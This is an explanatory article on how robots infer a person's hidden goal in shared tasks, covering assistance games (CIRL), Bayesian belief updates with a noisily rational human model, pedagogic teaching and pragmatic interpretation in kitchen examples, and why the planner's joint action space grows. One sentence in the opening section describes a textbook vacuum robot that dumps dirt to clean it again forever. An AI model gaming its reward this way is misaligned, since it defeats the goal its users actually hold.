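# How Robots Learn Hidden Human Preferences in Collaborative Tasks

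## Helping someone whose goal you do not know

Human–robot collaboration is the study of people and robots who work on one task in a shared space. Often only the person knows what the finished task should look like. A kitchen robot may be able to fetch, chop and boil without knowing which dish its partner has in mind. It must infer the dish during the cooking, mostly from what the partner does, and be of some use before it is sure. A common mathematical model of this situation, dating from 2016, is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward but only the human knows what it depends on. In this model, the human sometimes does best by taking an otherwise slightly worse action, because the robot learns more from it.

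*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes a typical exchange. A person asks for a quick Italian dinner and starts to boil water. Pasta and rice would both fit, but pasta seems more likely, so the robot fetches pasta, and the person adds it to the pot. The available ingredients could still make several pasta dishes, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white. The person answers "red", and the robot brings a tomato.

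Asking the person to name the dish at the start does not always work. As Ghose and colleagues point out, people find many goals hard to put into words, and the same ingredients can make countless recipes, so no menu could list them all. People also leave out what seems obvious to them. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, focuses on requirements that users expect but never state. For example, someone who silences their phone for a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through. And people state some goals wrongly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the assistance game, repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever.

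Questions help the robot identify a person's goal, but each one interrupts the person. Ghose and colleagues' robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the person's possible goals, and measures its uncertainty by the entropy, $H=-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$. With $n$ plausible goals, the robot asks only if $H > C(t)\log n$, where $C(t)$ represents how disruptive an interruption is. Since $\log n$ is the maximum entropy for $n$ goals, $C(t)$ is the fraction of maximum uncertainty that the robot must exceed before asking. This fraction jumps after every question and then falls steadily to a floor, which keeps the robot from asking too often. The choice of question also matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot uses a diagnosis of which reward features a person's demonstrations left unclear, and asks about those features with a short explanation of what the question concerns.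 In simulation and in a user study, it found the true reward faster than standard questioning did, but only on tabletop tasks with a few features.

Between questions, the robot has only the person's actions to go on. The rest of the problem is what those actions mean.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; "assistance game" is the later and broader name. It has these parts.

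| Symbol | Meaning | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the states the world can be in | what is on the counter, in the pot, in the cupboard |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | fetch, chop, boil, wait |
| $T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)$ | the probability of each next state, after both have acted | chopping a carrot leaves a chopped carrot |
| $\Theta$ | the possible reward parameters $\theta$ | the dishes the person might want |
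| $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ | the reward, the same for both players | 1 when the dish $\theta$ is ready, otherwise 0 |
| $P_0(s,\theta)$ | the prior over starting states and reward parameters | how likely each dish is before anyone moves |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much less a late dinner counts |

At the start, a state and a $\theta$ are drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, the human and the robot both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot cannot check the amount of the reward during the game, because it could then work out $\theta$. The state then changes, and the step repeats. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a version in which the two take turns, which changes little in what follows.

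A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi^H$ may use $\theta$ and everything that has happened so far; the robot's policy $\pi^R$ may use only what has happened so far. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest value, that is, the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

This formula does not separately reward the human for teaching or the robot for learning. If either happens in a good solution, it is because a better-informed robot increases the reward they share.

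### From an action to a belief

In the game, the robot's belief $b$ is a distribution over the reward parameters. When the human takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule changes it to

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a\mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,\pi^H(a\mid s,\theta')}$$

When the person acts, the robot raises or lowers the weight it gives each possible preference according to how likely someone with that preference would be to act that way. The robot therefore needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given preference acts.

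The usual one starts from the Q-value, $Q(s,a;\theta)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ now and continuing by a given plan. A perfectly rational person would always pick the action with the highest Q-value. Real people slip, so most work assumes a noisily rational human, also called a Boltzmann human, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi^H(a\mid s,\theta)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a;\theta)\big)$$

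The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always picking the best action.

Take a breakfast that could turn out to be fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait, with invented numbers. The robot starts with a belief of 0.3 in oatmeal and 0.7 in parfait. The person can boil water or fetch yogurt. For someone who wants oatmeal, boiling water has a Q-value of 10 and fetching yogurt 8; for someone who wants a parfait the values are the other way round. With $\beta=1$, an oatmeal-maker boils water with probability $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{8})\approx 0.88$ and a parfait-maker with probability 0.12. The person boils water. The new belief in oatmeal is

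$$\frac{0.3\times 0.88}{0.3\times 0.88+0.7\times 0.12}\approx 0.76$$

One action has reversed the robot's guess. The size of the change depends on $\beta$. The same observation leaves the belief at 0.3 when $\beta=0$, but raises it to 0.54 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.99 at $\beta=3$. A robot that assumes people are more careful than they are will therefore become too confident from too little evidence.

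Suppose the person cuts up fruit instead. Both dishes need fruit, so someone making either one is equally likely to cut it. The robot's belief therefore stays the same, even though the person has made progress. Ghose and colleagues note that this overlap is common in long tasks, where many intermediate steps serve several outcomes.

This also means that an action has no fixed meaning, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies as a distinctive feature of assistance games. How an action changes the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Boiling water suggests oatmeal only because people making parfaits seldom boil water. If they all made tea first, boiling water would not help the robot tell the two goals apart.

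### What plain watching leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is older than the assistance game, infers a person's reward from their behaviour. It assumes that the person pursues their own reward well and ignores the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in an obvious way to build a helpful robot, which is to have it watch the person, run IRL, and then act on the inferred reward.

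One problem with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is easy to fix. IRL can infer from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but the robot should aim for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. The assistance game solves this by making the human's reward the robot's objective, so the robot is rewarded when the person gets coffee.

The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as fast as possible shows a watching robot very little. A better lesson would include where the spare beans are and what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot might also ask about the button with the steam symbol or brew a bad cup itself. Plain IRL doesn't account for any of this, because none of it is the quickest way to get coffee.

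A literal human simply pursues the goal, and a literal robot assumes that every human does so. The pair can do quite well. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the forerunner of the assistance game, models this pair. It treats the human as part of the environment, with a fixed policy that produces clues about a hidden goal, such as which dish to cook. The assistant is then the only decision-maker, and its task is a standard partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent plans step by step while part of the state, here the goal, is hidden from it. The assistant starts from a Boltzmann model of the user, updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule, and chooses actions with a shortcut that does not account for gathering information.

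They tried it on twelve computer science graduate students in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could open doors, fetch, mix and heat, but it could not pour, because pouring can't be undone. With one version of the shortcut, the students needed 1,175 actions for tasks that take 3,188 without help, an average saving of about 64 percent. With another version, they needed 1,458 actions instead of 3,175, an average saving of about 54 percent. The figures without help assume a user who never wastes a move, so if anything the comparison understates the savings.

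Fern and colleagues also prove why such a simple helper can succeed. Suppose the user accepts any useful offer and loses nothing by ignoring a useless one. Then every ignored offer rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so an assistant facing eight equally likely goals makes at most three wrong offers. But this result depends on people's actions revealing their goals. In the general model, planning is as hard as for any POMDP, and the proof relies on cases where the human's actions reveal practically nothing until it is too late for the assistant to use the information.

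Fern and colleagues assume that the human "is oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant", and they say that relaxing this assumption would be interesting. The human therefore follows a fixed policy, which cannot respond to what the robot knows. A person cutting fruit for breakfast might notice the robot hesitating and boil the water first to make their goal clearer, but an oblivious human would have no reason to do so.

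### One planner for two players

Treating the human as a second decision-maker seems to require a lot of computation. The general problem of several agents cooperating while each sees different things is a decentralised POMDP. It is much harder to solve than an ordinary POMDP because each agent has to keep track of what the others may have seen and may believe. Known methods take doubly exponential time.

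Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistance game escapes this. For any assistance game there is an ordinary, single-agent POMDP with

$$|S|\cdot|\Theta|$$

states that can match the total reward of every pair of policies in the original. A kitchen with 1,000 distinguishable arrangements and 8 possible dishes becomes a POMDP with 8,000 states.

The proof imagines a coordinator who sees what both players see, which is everything except $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human an instruction for every possible $\theta$, such as one action if the human wants soup and another if they want salad. The human, who knows $\theta$, follows the instruction that applies. This works because $\theta$ is the only private information and is fixed at the start. In a general decentralised problem, the coordinator would also have to allow for every possible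 private history of observations, and the number of these histories multiplies with each step.

There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the human uses these and $\theta$ itself. The belief is a sufficient statistic, so the robot can discard the record of who fetched what and when, as long as it keeps the current probability of each dish.

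This approach has two problems. First, the planner's joint action space, the set of combined choices to consider at one step, gets much bigger because each choice now pairs a robot action with a whole set of instructions for the human. Second, the coordinator doesn't exist, and nobody can program the human half of the plan. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral thesis that develops the 2016 work, shows how much this can matter.

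Suppose a person demonstrates routes to a robot on a practice map where lava makes no difference and several routes are equally good for everybody. Half of all people like lava and half dislike it just as strongly. Later the robot must choose alone between a place with lava and a place without. If people pick among the good routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. This arrangement is stable because people have no reason to pick differently when the robot will guess anyway. If people who like lava always take one good route, people who dislike it take another, and the robot knows this code, it chooses correctly every time without making anyone's route worse. This arrangement is also stable, and it is better than guessing. The same code with the routes swapped works equally well, but a robot that has learned the swapped code will choose wrongly every time if people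 use the original. Calculating a best pair of policies therefore doesn't explain how a person and a robot who have never met would come to use the same pair.

### Paperclips and staples

Whether teaching ever beats efficiency can be settled with a pencil. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game with one move each. The human makes two items of office supplies: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is

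$$\theta p+(1-\theta)q$$

where $\theta$ is how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples. To the robot every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first.

The robot moves last and will learn nothing more, and the reward is linear in $\theta$, so the robot's best action is the one that would be best if $\theta$ equalled its average under the robot's belief. Ninety paperclips are better than fifty of each when $90\theta>50$, so the robot should choose them when that average is above 5/9. It should choose ninety staples when the average is below 4/9.

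A literal human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below one half and two paperclips if it is above. Making one of each is a best choice only when $\theta$ is exactly one half. A literal robot that sees two staples infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, and makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is exactly one half and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45.

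Now let the human know how the robot will respond. The choice is no longer among pairs of items. It is among these totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Paperclips and staples in all | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 0 and 92 | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 and 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 and 0 | $92\theta$ |

Making one of each is at least as good as making two paperclips when $51\ge 92\theta$, or $\theta\le 51/92$ (about 0.554). It is at least as good as making two staples when $51\ge 92(1-\theta)$, or $\theta\ge 41/92$ (about 0.446). Between those values the human should make one of each, even though another choice has a higher immediate value unless $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

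At $\theta=0.52$, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so the human gives up 0.04 by making one of each. The robot then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. If the human had made two paperclips, the robot would have made 90 more, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84.

The robot has no reason to change its replies when it learns the human's new policy. If the human makes one of each, the robot can now infer that $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The average is still one half, so 50 of each is still the best reply. If the human makes two staples, the average is now about 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better reply than before. Each player's policy is therefore the best response to the other's. The literal human's policy cannot be part of such a pair, because once the robot responds to it, the human does better by switching to a different policy. Hadfield-Menell and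 colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well rather than ones that earn the most reward.

The gain from teaching is tiny, though. With a literal human, the pair averages a total of 69 over all values of $\theta$. Teaching changes the outcome only in the middle band, about 11 percent of cases, and adds 2.5 there on average, which raises the overall average by 25/92, or about 0.27. A robot that knew $\theta$ from the beginning would bring the average to only about 69.28, so teaching captures nearly all of the value of full knowledge. The example proves that efficient behaviour can be the wrong behaviour, but estimating how much that might matter requires a task where the robot has more to get wrong.

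### Showing a robot the whole map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in the second half of their paper. A simulated human, following one of two computed policies, steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and the robot drives itself for the second half. Rewards spread out from a few known centres, and $\theta$ sets how good or bad it is to be near each one. The robot estimates $\theta$ with a standard IRL method that treats better routes as exponentially more likely.

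The expert policy collects as much reward as it can. In the example they picture, it heads straight for the best spot and stays there, and the robot learns where the best spot is and hardly anything else. The instructive policy visits both of the good areas. It picks its route $\tau$ by the rule

$$\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the route's exposure to each centre, and the first term is the reward the route earns. The robot learns by matching the exposures it has seen, so the second term penalises routes whose exposures differ from $\phi_\theta$, the exposures the robot should learn. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to teach more clearly.

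The thesis compares the two policies on 500 random reward parameters, with three centres and with ten. The main measure is regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of the parameters instead of their true values. With three centres, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones, and with ten it was 16.1 and 4.3. These effects are very large compared with those for the office supplies, and the thesis reports that the instructive policy did significantly better on every measure.

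With ten centres, the robot's estimate of the reward remained poor. Its squared error fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, while regret fell by almost three quarters, so the robot had learned little beyond what it needed for driving. The 2016 paper calls the gap in regret especially large with ten centres, though at 11.8 it is barely larger than the 11.1 with three. But the thesis, which also considers the other measures, finds a larger gap with three centres and treats that case as the easier teaching problem.

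In this experiment only the human adapts. The robot still assumes it is watching an expert, but it learns more because the demonstrator knows how it will interpret each route. Hadfield-Menell varied $\beta$, how rational the robot takes the human to be, and found the lowest regret at a middling value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any route. If the robot expects perfection, the demonstrator can't help it distinguish between the many rewards that have the same best route.

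## Soup or salad: reading a pause as a message

In the map experiment, only the human adapted. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets both partners adapt. The simulated human is pedagogic, meaning that it chooses actions partly to inform the robot. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets each action as the choice of a pedagogic human.

The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. Someone who hears "I ate some of the biscuits" concludes that a few are left. The sentence would also be true if the speaker had eaten them all, but then the speaker would have said "all". So the listener learns from a word the speaker did not use. A pragmatic robot can learn in the same way from an action the human did not take, even when the human does nothing.

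### A kitchen where the human needs the robot

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with three ingredients.

| Ingredient | Possible states | For soup | For salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinach | absent, chopped | absent | chopped |
| Tomatoes | absent, chopped, puréed | puréed | chopped |
| Bread | absent, sliced, toasted | toasted | toasted |

The food can be in $2\times3\times3=18$ states. Tomatoes need chopping before anyone can purée them, and bread needs slicing before anyone can toast it. Both partners can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast, so the human can't finish either dish alone. The team earns its reward only by making the dish the human has in mind, which the human cannot or will not name.

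Much of the work is the same for the soup and the salad, so the robot can chop tomatoes and toast bread without knowing which one the human wants. It has to know before it adds spinach, which would spoil the soup, or purées the tomatoes, which would spoil the salad.

### How teachers and learners reason about each other

A human who plans around the robot's interpretation has to think about what the robot believes. The robot then has to think about what the human thinks it believes, and so on without end. The coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof avoids this regress, but only if both partners are perfectly rational and agree on their policies beforehand. Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution for people who meet neither condition, and they adapted one from cognitive science.

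Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who knows which hypothesis $h$ is true and picks an example $d$ to show a learner. The learner knows that the teacher is trying to help. Two equations describe them:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

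The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the truth. The parameter $\alpha$, which Shafto and colleagues set to 1, controls how strong this preference is. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's probability of choosing each example as the likelihood. Each equation depends on the other's solution, so a solution is a fixed point, where the teacher's choices lead to the learner's inferences and vice versa. One way to find a fixed point is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what a learner would infer, then how a teacher would respond to that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

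Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a game small enough to work through by hand. A teacher has in mind an unbroken stretch of one, two or three squares in a line of three. The teacher picks two of the squares and reveals whether each is inside the stretch. Suppose the left square is inside and the right one is outside. The stretch could be the left square alone, or the left and middle squares together. If the teacher picked the squares at random, both stretches are equally likely.

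But a teacher who meant the left square alone could have avoided the ambiguity by revealing that the left square is inside and the middle one outside, or that the middle and right squares are both outside. A teacher who meant the left and middle squares had no unambiguous pair to reveal. The learner can therefore treat the teacher's choice of an ambiguous example as evidence for the two-square stretch. Its belief in that stretch rises from 0.5 under a literal reading to 0.625 after one round of this reasoning and 0.69 after two, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

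People do something similar. In a two-dimensional version of the game, Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach rectangles by marking two points. After adjusting for area, 87 percent of the points they marked inside a rectangle were in its corners, where they rule out the most alternatives. Other students, shown two points inside a rectangle that they believed a teacher had picked, drew rectangles with those points near the corners. Students who had picked the points themselves showed no such tendency. The evidence is limited because no student had an actual partner, and those who had not first practised as teachers showed only two of the three effects the model predicts for learners.

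### When the goal is dinner

The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model tries to maximise the learner's belief in the truth. The human in ChefWorld wants a meal, so Fisac and colleagues have the human maximise the team's expected reward instead. The human teaches only because a better-informed robot is a better helper. As long as the robot's next useful job is slicing bread, which both dishes need, the human gains nothing by revealing the dish. The human would also never ruin the soup just to make the robot's belief more accurate.

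Their solution consists of four linked equations that share the quantity $Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, the total reward the team can expect if the human wants dish $\theta$, the food is in state $s$, the robot's belief is $b$, and the two partners now take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$. Fisac and colleagues let the human see the robot's action before choosing, reasoning that people can usually predict a robot's next action once they see it begin.

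The first equation is the human's choice rule, the familiar Boltzmann model:

$$\pi^H(a^H\mid s,b,a^R,\theta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big)$$

The important difference from the literal human is that $Q$ depends on the robot's belief, $b$. An action that moves this belief towards the right dish has a higher Q-value if the robot will then help more, so the human is more likely to choose it. People can't see a robot's belief, so in the model they estimate it from what the robot does, and their errors count as part of the noise in their choices.

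The second equation is the robot's belief update:

$$b'(\theta)\propto\pi^H(a^H\mid s,b,a^R,\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

The robot applies Bayes' rule as in the breakfast example, but it now models the human as pedagogic. This change alone makes the robot pragmatic.

The third equation is the robot's choice:

$$\pi^R(s,b)=\arg\max_{a^R}\sum_{\theta,\,a^H}b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,b,a^R,\theta)\,Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

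For each possible action, the robot averages the team's expected reward over the dishes the human might want and the ways the human might respond. Unlike the human, it always picks the best action. The Q-values also account for how the robot's actions will change its later beliefs, so the robot can value a move that gives the human a good chance to reveal the dish.

The fourth is a Bellman equation, which breaks the value of acting now into the immediate reward and the value of the situation that follows:

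$$Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',b',a'^H,\pi^R(s',b');\theta)\big]+R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$ and the human's next action $a'^H$. The second equation gives the robot's next belief $b'$, and the third gives its next action.

In an ordinary POMDP, the designer supplies the probability of every clue in advance, as Fern and colleagues did with their fixed model of the user. In ChefWorld, the clue is an action by a human who is also planning. To calculate how good waiting is for the human, the planner needs the robot's belief after a wait. That belief depends on how likely a human who wants soup is to wait, compared with one who wants salad. Those probabilities depend on how good waiting is for each of them, which is what the planner is calculating.

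The planner resolves this circularity by working backwards from the last turn, where the Q-value is just the reward because no turns follow. One turn earlier, the planner already has the value of every situation that could follow, so it only needs to find a fixed point for that turn, which is a set of choice probabilities and a way of interpreting them that reproduce each other. It then moves back another turn. For the two-recipe game, Fisac and colleagues did this over a grid of possible beliefs. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) note in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this approach, unlike their own faster method, does not guarantee the best solution.

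### The turn when nothing happens

In the two-recipe game, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits.

A literal robot assumes that the human behaves as if the robot already knew the dish. A human who wanted salad could then also wait and leave the spinach to the robot, so the pause is only weak evidence against salad. The robot never infers that the human wants soup, and the pair fails. Poor planning doesn't explain the failure, because Fisac and colleagues let the literal robot solve its full POMDP, without the kind of shortcut that Fern and colleagues used.

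A pragmatic robot assumes that the human is taking the robot's uncertainty into account. A human who wanted salad would have added the spinach in the second turn, both to advance the dish and to remove any doubt. This human did not, so the robot concludes that the goal is soup and finishes making it. The human makes the same moves in both versions, so the robot's interpretation alone accounts for the difference between failure and success in this episode.

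An example with invented numbers shows how the interpretation supports itself. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to salad and 0.2 to soup, the human can either add spinach or wait, and $\beta=5$. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the human waits, the robot will make the dish to which it assigns the higher probability.

The literal robot imagines a partner who takes its knowledge of the dish for granted. If that partner wants soup, waiting is worth 1 and spinach 0, so the partner waits with probability 0.99. If the partner wants salad, both actions are worth 1, so the partner waits half the time. A wait therefore raises the robot's belief in soup only to

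$$\frac{0.2\times0.99}{0.2\times0.99+0.8\times0.5}\approx0.33$$

and the robot goes on with the salad.

Suppose instead that the robot switches to soup when the human waits, and that the human knows this. Waiting is then worth 0 to someone who wants salad, so they wait with a probability of only about 0.007. If the human does wait, the robot assigns a probability of about 0.97 to them wanting soup. That is easily enough to make it switch, which matches what the human expected, so this pair of expectation and interpretation is a fixed point.

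### Four recipes and a noisier human

Fisac and colleagues also computed solutions for a game with four recipes, in which the robot starts with no idea which one the human wants. They varied $\beta$, which sets how reliably the simulated human chooses. The second column of the table shows how often a human with each value of $\beta$ would choose an action certain to fail over one certain to succeed.

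| Simulated human | Wrong choice between success and failure | Success with standard IRL | Success with pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 27% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| $\beta=2.5$ | 8% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| $\beta=5$ | 0.7% | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0% | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At $\beta=1$, both pairs do badly. The human makes so many mistakes that a missing action is weak evidence, and some of the mistakes presumably spoil the dish. The IRL pair succeeds slightly less than one time in four, which is the rate a robot would achieve by guessing a recipe and making it undisturbed. At $\beta=2.5$, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot succeed about as often as the IRL pair does with a human who never errs. At $\beta=5$, they succeed more than twice as often as the IRL pair, and the gap between the pairs, 0.52, is the largest in the table.

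Even with a perfectly rational human, the IRL pair fails 29 percent of the time. When the same actions are efficient for several dishes, more careful behaviour doesn't remove the ambiguity. A misunderstanding is also much more serious in ChefWorld than it was with the paperclips and staples, because it ruins the whole meal.

However, these humans are all simulated, and each behaves exactly as the robot's human model assumes, including the value of $\beta$. The results therefore show how well the solution works when its assumptions hold. Both partners also change between the IRL column, where the human ignores what the robot infers, and the last column, where the human teaches. The table therefore cannot separate the benefit of better signals from that of better interpretation. It also does not cover a pragmatic robot that wrongly assumes its partner is teaching.

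### Blue for red

Fisac and colleagues also acknowledge that the equations may have more than one solution, just as either of two codes would work for the lava routes. In their example, the human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The robot could fetch the colour that matches the button or the other colour, and either code works perfectly if the human uses it too.

Some solutions are also worse than others. In the invented soup example, the robot could ignore waiting and always make salad. The human then gets salad whatever they do, so they have no reason to signal which dish they want. Like the arrangement in which the robot guesses about lava, this one is stable and satisfies the equations. But it produces the right dish only 80 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent when waiting means soup.

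Fisac and colleagues reply that people are good at settling on the same solution. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal points" for solutions that people settle on because they stand out. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match, many choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would work equally well. Matching a blue button to a blue object stands out in the same way.

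*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes this reply more precise by using the literal human as the shared starting point. Both partners start from what someone simply pursuing the goal would do, and build their code from there. Shafto and colleagues similarly start from a teacher who picks examples at random, because specifying the start is enough to select a single solution. They also distinguish natural signs, which mean something before anyone agrees on a code, from arbitrary ones such as words. Adding spinach is a natural sign of salad because it advances the salad and ruins the soup, so no sensible pair would use it to mean soup. The buttons are arbitrary signs. Waiting is somewhere in between. It spoils neither dish, so its meaning depends much more on what the partners expect of each other.

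A machine may not find the same things salient as a person. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on coordination questions that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning did not help, and one model's long deliberations often ended with an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a shuffled list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised coordination to the human level or above. The main comparison used open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss, which newer systems have since overtaken. It measured how well the models matched one another,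 not whether a person and a model would pick the same answer.

People also use codes that are not natural focal points. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. They calculated how often each play should fail if hints had only their literal meaning, and compared this with the actual failure rate. People and trained agents differed most when someone played a card straight after a hint about a different card. When the hint was about colour, people's failure rate was 61 percentage points lower than the literal prediction, while the most advanced agents' rate was only 14 points lower. But these people belonged to a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. A stranger would not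 know what such a hint meant, even if they were good at finding focal points.

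## Sandwich or soup: counting and shrinking the joint action space

Fisac and colleagues solved kitchens with two and four recipes. Planning gets much harder with more recipes, because the coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof has to give the human an instruction for each one. Malik and colleagues used a second simulated kitchen to test how quickly planning becomes unmanageable, and found a way to avoid most of the extra work.

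Malik and colleagues model a kitchen with $m$ recipes and $n$ ingredients. The state records how many units of each ingredient are ready. On each turn, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of any ingredient or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise. The robot starts out considering every recipe equally likely, and the human can't tell it which dish to make. In the main example, a sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Even with these simple rules, one version the researchers solved had about $10^{10}$ states.

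### What the planner has to choose between

With $n$ ingredients, each partner has $n+1$ actions, including doing nothing, so there are $(n+1)^2$ possible pairs of actions per turn. If the only ingredients are bread and tomatoes, there are nine pairs.

To find the best pair of policies, a planner has to choose more than one of these nine pairs. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out, what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, so the planner has to choose the human's actions for all the recipes together.

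A decision rule is a complete table of these actions, one for each possible reward parameter:

$$\delta^H:\Theta\to A^H$$

One decision rule is "make bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their coordinator, which assigns such rules, from the control theory paper *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). In that paper, the coordinator gives each controller a rule called a prescription, and ordinary POMDP algorithms can find the best prescriptions.

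The human has $|A^H|$ possible actions for each of $|\Theta|$ recipes, which makes $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ decision rules. The planner combines each rule with one robot action. It can't give the robot a different action for each recipe, because the robot doesn't know which recipe applies. The planner's joint action space, counted as pairs of a decision rule and a robot action, therefore has size

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|=(n+1)^{m+1}$$

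The table compares this with the number of action pairs and the number of actions open to the robot alone.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Pairs of actions | Pairs of a decision rule and a robot action | Robot actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2,187 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 3,125 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 64 | 512 | 8 |

Each new recipe multiplies the planner's choices by $n+1$, even though it doesn't change what can happen in a single turn. With two ingredients and 20 recipes, the planner would have more than ten billion choices per turn.

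*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classes the coordinator as an exact reduction, meaning that a theorem guarantees the single-agent problem has the same values and solutions as the original game. Such reductions have a drawback, which in the kitchen example is that the joint action space grows exponentially.

### Why 27 choices are already too many

Value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, works backwards from the last turn, building conditional plans at each turn. A conditional plan $\sigma=(a,v)$ has an action $a$ to take now and a table $v$ that gives a follow-up plan for each possible observation. In this kitchen, the observation is what the human has just done. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot prepares meat now, then prepares bread if the human prepares bread, tomatoes if the human prepares tomatoes, and nothing if the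 human prepares meat.

For each plan, value iteration stores an $\alpha$-vector, which lists how much the plan is worth in every state. The state here includes the hidden recipe as well as the food on the counter. The Bellman update calculates this list from the lists for the follow-up plans:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_z P(s',z\mid s,a)\,\alpha_{v(z)}(s')$$

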